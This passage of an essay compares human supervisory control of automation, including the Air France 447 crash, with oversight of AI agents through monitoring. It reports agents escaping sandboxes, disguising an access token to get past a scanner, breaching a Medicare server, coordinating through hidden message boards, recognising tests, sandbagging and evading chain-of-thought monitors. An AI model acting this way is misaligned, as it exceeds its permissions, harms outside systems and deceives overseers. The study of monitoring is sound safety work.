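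Sheridan and Ferrell proposed giving the robot its own feedback controller, so that the fast corrections wouldn't have to cross the radio link. The person would send goals such as "pick up that rock" and check on progress. Sheridan called this supervisory control and later divided the supervisor's work into planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the results.

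In 1976 he also proposed a rule, which Gawron quotes, for choosing between steering and supervising. People should steer when the error alone doesn't reveal enough, or when their own movements help them discover how the machine is responding. They should let the machine steer if steering would keep them from looking at other important displays.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. With more automation, people and machines performed better in normal operation, and people's workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and knew less about what was happening. These problems were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information and recommended or chose actions.

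An experiment with 30 maritime students, which Gawron also describes, suggests one reason. Some students used a program that diagnosed faults in a ship's systems automatically. Others used a program that gave the same advice but required them to enter readings first. The students with the automatic program took more wrong actions. When both groups later worked without the programs, the students who had entered readings were more methodical.

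Researchers disagree about whether Onnasch and colleagues' result applies to real workplaces. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) studied licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and didn't find the expected trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested for it. Professional crews may be less vulnerable than volunteers working alone because they have years of training, written procedures and several people watching the same plant.

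### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and the automatic control of engine power switched off. The flight controls also changed to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

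According to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigators, the BEA, the pilots could have kept the aircraft safe by holding a suitable nose angle and engine power, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required. The airspeed readings were inconsistent for slightly less than a minute. But one of the two pilots in the cockpit repeatedly pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

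The crew never identified the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The BEA lists several possible reasons. The cockpit had no display of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, the crew may have thought they were flying too fast, and an instrument that shows which way to steer sometimes indicated that they should raise the nose.

The stall warning became misleading. Its software ignored the angle sensors when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, because it treated their readings as invalid. The aircraft was falling with its nose so high that the measured speed dropped below this limit, and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back. A pilot who judged each action by whether it silenced the warning would have learned to pull the nose up, whereas the operators in the experiments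 that Weir and Phatak analysed could see the dot move away when they pushed the stick the wrong way.

The two pilots also had no training in flying by hand or using the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. The BEA recommended regular practice in manual flying, including recovery from stalls at high altitude. In 1983, Bainbridge had recommended simulator practice, but she warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. She thought operators should therefore learn general strategies as well as specific responses.

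## How well does watching outputs work for overseeing AI systems?

People who oversee AI agents are in a similar position to the crew of flight 447, who had to judge an aircraft from its instruments. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running code or using websites. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, which engineers can't read as they would an ordinary program. Overseers mostly watch what the agent does and intervene when it goes wrong.

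Overseeing an AI system by watching its outputs is a feedback loop. How well it works depends on what the overseers measure, what standard they compare it with, who makes the correction, and how late the correction comes.

### What overseers measure

Overseers can read an agent's actions and answers, and often its "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document about one of its models, compares automated monitors that receive the agent's actions and their results, only its chain of thought, or both. In practice, OpenAI uses the monitor that receives both.

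A model's actions alone are usually enough to reveal highly destructive behavior. They are less useful for explaining why a model did badly on a test, because it may lack the ability or may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The chain of thought can help distinguish the two.

The standard for an agent is a set of instructions, which can have gaps, unlike a thermostat's single set point. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to slip harmful code into their software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

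The correction can come from a user, an automated monitor or an engineer on call. Human reviewers have to find a few serious cases among many minor ones, and people are poor at watching for rare events. When OpenAI re-ran 54,218 of its own past coding tasks in a simulation, its monitor flagged minor problems in 13.62% of Astra's attempts and serious ones in 34 attempts, which is more than 200 minor cases for each serious one. Sorting the flags by severity helps, provided the monitor sorts them correctly.

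Asking for approval is another safeguard, but it works only if the agent waits for the answer. In AISI's tests, Astra asked the user for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

### From single actions to sequences

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with an internal model that could work on a task for very long periods. In one test, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's messaging system, but the contest's instructions called for posting them on a public website. The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its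 results publicly.

OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Closing the post couldn't take back information that other people had already used, whereas a heater can warm a room that has cooled.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions. A scanner detected an access token, a kind of password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own, although the model had openly written that it was getting round the scanner.

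OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session for the user to check. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

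This evidence is encouraging but modest. The replay used situations that OpenAI already knew about, and the company judged the results itself. Any count of incidents from a monitor also leaves out the ones it misses.

OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and tables of emergency procedures have the same problem. OpenAI turned each incident into a new test, which is like adding a procedure to the table. Monitoring, by contrast, can catch some failures that no existing test or procedure covers.

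A delay in monitoring is also harmful if the system can change a great deal before the correction arrives, as in the heated room with the late thermometer. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents that reviews each session within 30 minutes after it ends. If an agent escaped its sandbox after one hour and kept working for another seven, the review could come seven and a half hours after the escape.

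### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an unreleased agent to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article by Information Age (2026), reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a website of statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the website's server without a password, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

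The table gives dates in Australian time. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare.

| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the website | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | by 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness | 15 September | 88 |

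The breach happened between about four and five in the morning, so only a monitor that could interrupt the agent as it worked could have stopped it. Later action could only repair the website and prevent a repeat. Because of the delay, Services Australia did not know for 84 days about a weakness that somebody else might also have found.

Most of the 88 days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company found it while reviewing old training incidents, after its agents had attacked another company. It took another 29 days to notify Services Australia. The email went to an address for public tip-offs and sat unread for almost 36 hours, a small part of the total delay.

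The website's owner had not noticed the breach either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems had failed to detect it.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned to report breaches even with only partial information. It had also begun to monitor models in real time during tests. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* credits the new measures with allowing OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This was much faster than the earlier 83 days, but the agent had still gained access.

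People outside a company can also notice its agents' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found OpenAI agents had been leaving messages for each other on a German wiki. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after the site received visits that the researchers linked to OpenAI. They inferred that the company had probably found out and shut the agents down, though it had not disclosed the episode.

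### A warning that nobody acted on

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI staff saw early signs of trouble but didn't act on them in time. The company's agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. On 12 May, one agent left a note for the others in a service that stored software packages, and on 26 May an agent used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May.

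In early July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. The people who led the response didn't know about the message board and erased it by accident during their repairs, and the tests started again. By 8 July, the agents had built a new message board and found another route to the internet. On 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, about seven weeks after the internal team's first observations and eight days after the break-in. During those eight days, the agents took passwords and other credentials from Hugging Face and gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

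Feedback can often correct a deviation without identifying its cause. But repairing the visible damage isn't enough when AI agents, unlike a draught, look for another route after engineers close one. By Ashby's law, the overseers need enough different responses to match the variety of routes the agents can find.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of the same kinds of behaviour.

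For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A fast-moving agent can still do a lot in that time, and OpenAI's long-term aim is automatic shutdown.

### When the system recognises a test

Ashby's buyer could choose between two water baths by testing them for a day, because a water bath behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. But an AI system may detect the test and behave differently.

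Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examined Astra in six simulated settings. In one, the model had to label data for research on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause.

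Across Apollo's tests, Astra often wrote in its chain of thought that it was being evaluated. It did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Partly because of this, and partly because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

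A simple calculation shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose a system always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises a fraction *a* of them. If it misbehaves at rate *r* the rest of the time, the testers observe a rate of

r(1 − a)

If a system never misbehaves in tests it recognises, its real rate of misbehaviour is twice the observed rate when it recognises half the tests, and a hundred times the observed rate when it recognises 99% of them. On this assumption, a recognition rate of 50.6% would raise Astra's rate of falsifying labels only from 0.17% to about 0.34%. That correction could be too small, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and it may be best at recognising the tests that most tempt it to misbehave.

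In OpenAI's simulation of past coding tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To allow for this, OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had shown such awareness, and the difference was then about 57%. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but unstated awareness still could.

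Recognizing a simulation can also make a system look worse than it is. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outsiders only when it has correctly worked out that they don't exist, the attacks are weaker evidence of danger. But it could mistake real outsiders for simulated ones. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies described real parts of their environment as simulated, then went beyond their instructions.

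### When the written reasoning becomes less informative

Changes to an AI model can make its chain of thought a worse measurement, whereas better insulation in a room doesn't make the thermometer less accurate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down evidence of its own misbehaviour, and better able to control what it writes. Forkast reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, and calls the rise an improvement. OpenAI considers it undesirable, because readers can trust a model's reasoning less if the model can shape it for them.

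When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, the model sometimes wrote much less, which occasionally let it evade a monitor that read only its chain of thought. When instructed to deliberately underperform, it could do so without a specialised monitor detecting it. It could also complete more tasks without any written reasoning. AISI's results suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold, measured by how long a person would need.

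Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do, not how often it would evade monitoring without being told to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so misbehaviour that requires long reasoning may still leave readable evidence.

Developers can damage this measurement by using it to correct the model. If training penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model might learn to cheat without writing about it, much as the doctor's practice shortened its appointment book while patients waited just as long. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning. It is still investigating why Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during training.

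Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that can pass information through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text, so it can do more work without writing anything down. OpenAI says it is quite confident that design changes did not cause the increase in control. According to Fortune (2026), some outside experts worried about the design, mainly because they feared other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

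If later models show similar declines, OpenAI expects to soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It relies mainly on training models to behave well and treats monitoring as an extra layer of protection. But it also needs to check that the training has worked, and it says auditors will need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Looking inside

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity. Ashby's black box supports this approach, because examining the mechanism might show how a system would behave in an untried situation when a record of its inputs and outputs may not. There is probably something to find, since the theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that an agent able to pursue many long goals must have information about its environment.

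OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. One way to build such a monitor is to record activations during known examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, then train a detector to tell them apart. The detector doesn't need a chain of thought, so it could work on tasks that a model completes without writing anything. It might also give a warning before the model acts, which would make it a form of compensation.

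Like other compensation, this depends on knowing what the early signal means. Researchers have to learn that from examples whose outcome they already know, so mistakes in judging behaviour carry over into the detector. A detector trained on models that were told to lie might miss a model that lies without being told to. Training a model to satisfy the detector could also make the detector less reliable, as with the chain of thought.

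Even an accurate reading of a network's internal activity would not show everything its actions had changed in the outside world. After the Medicare breach, Services Australia needed to know what the agent had done to its server. OpenAI reported that the agent had read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.
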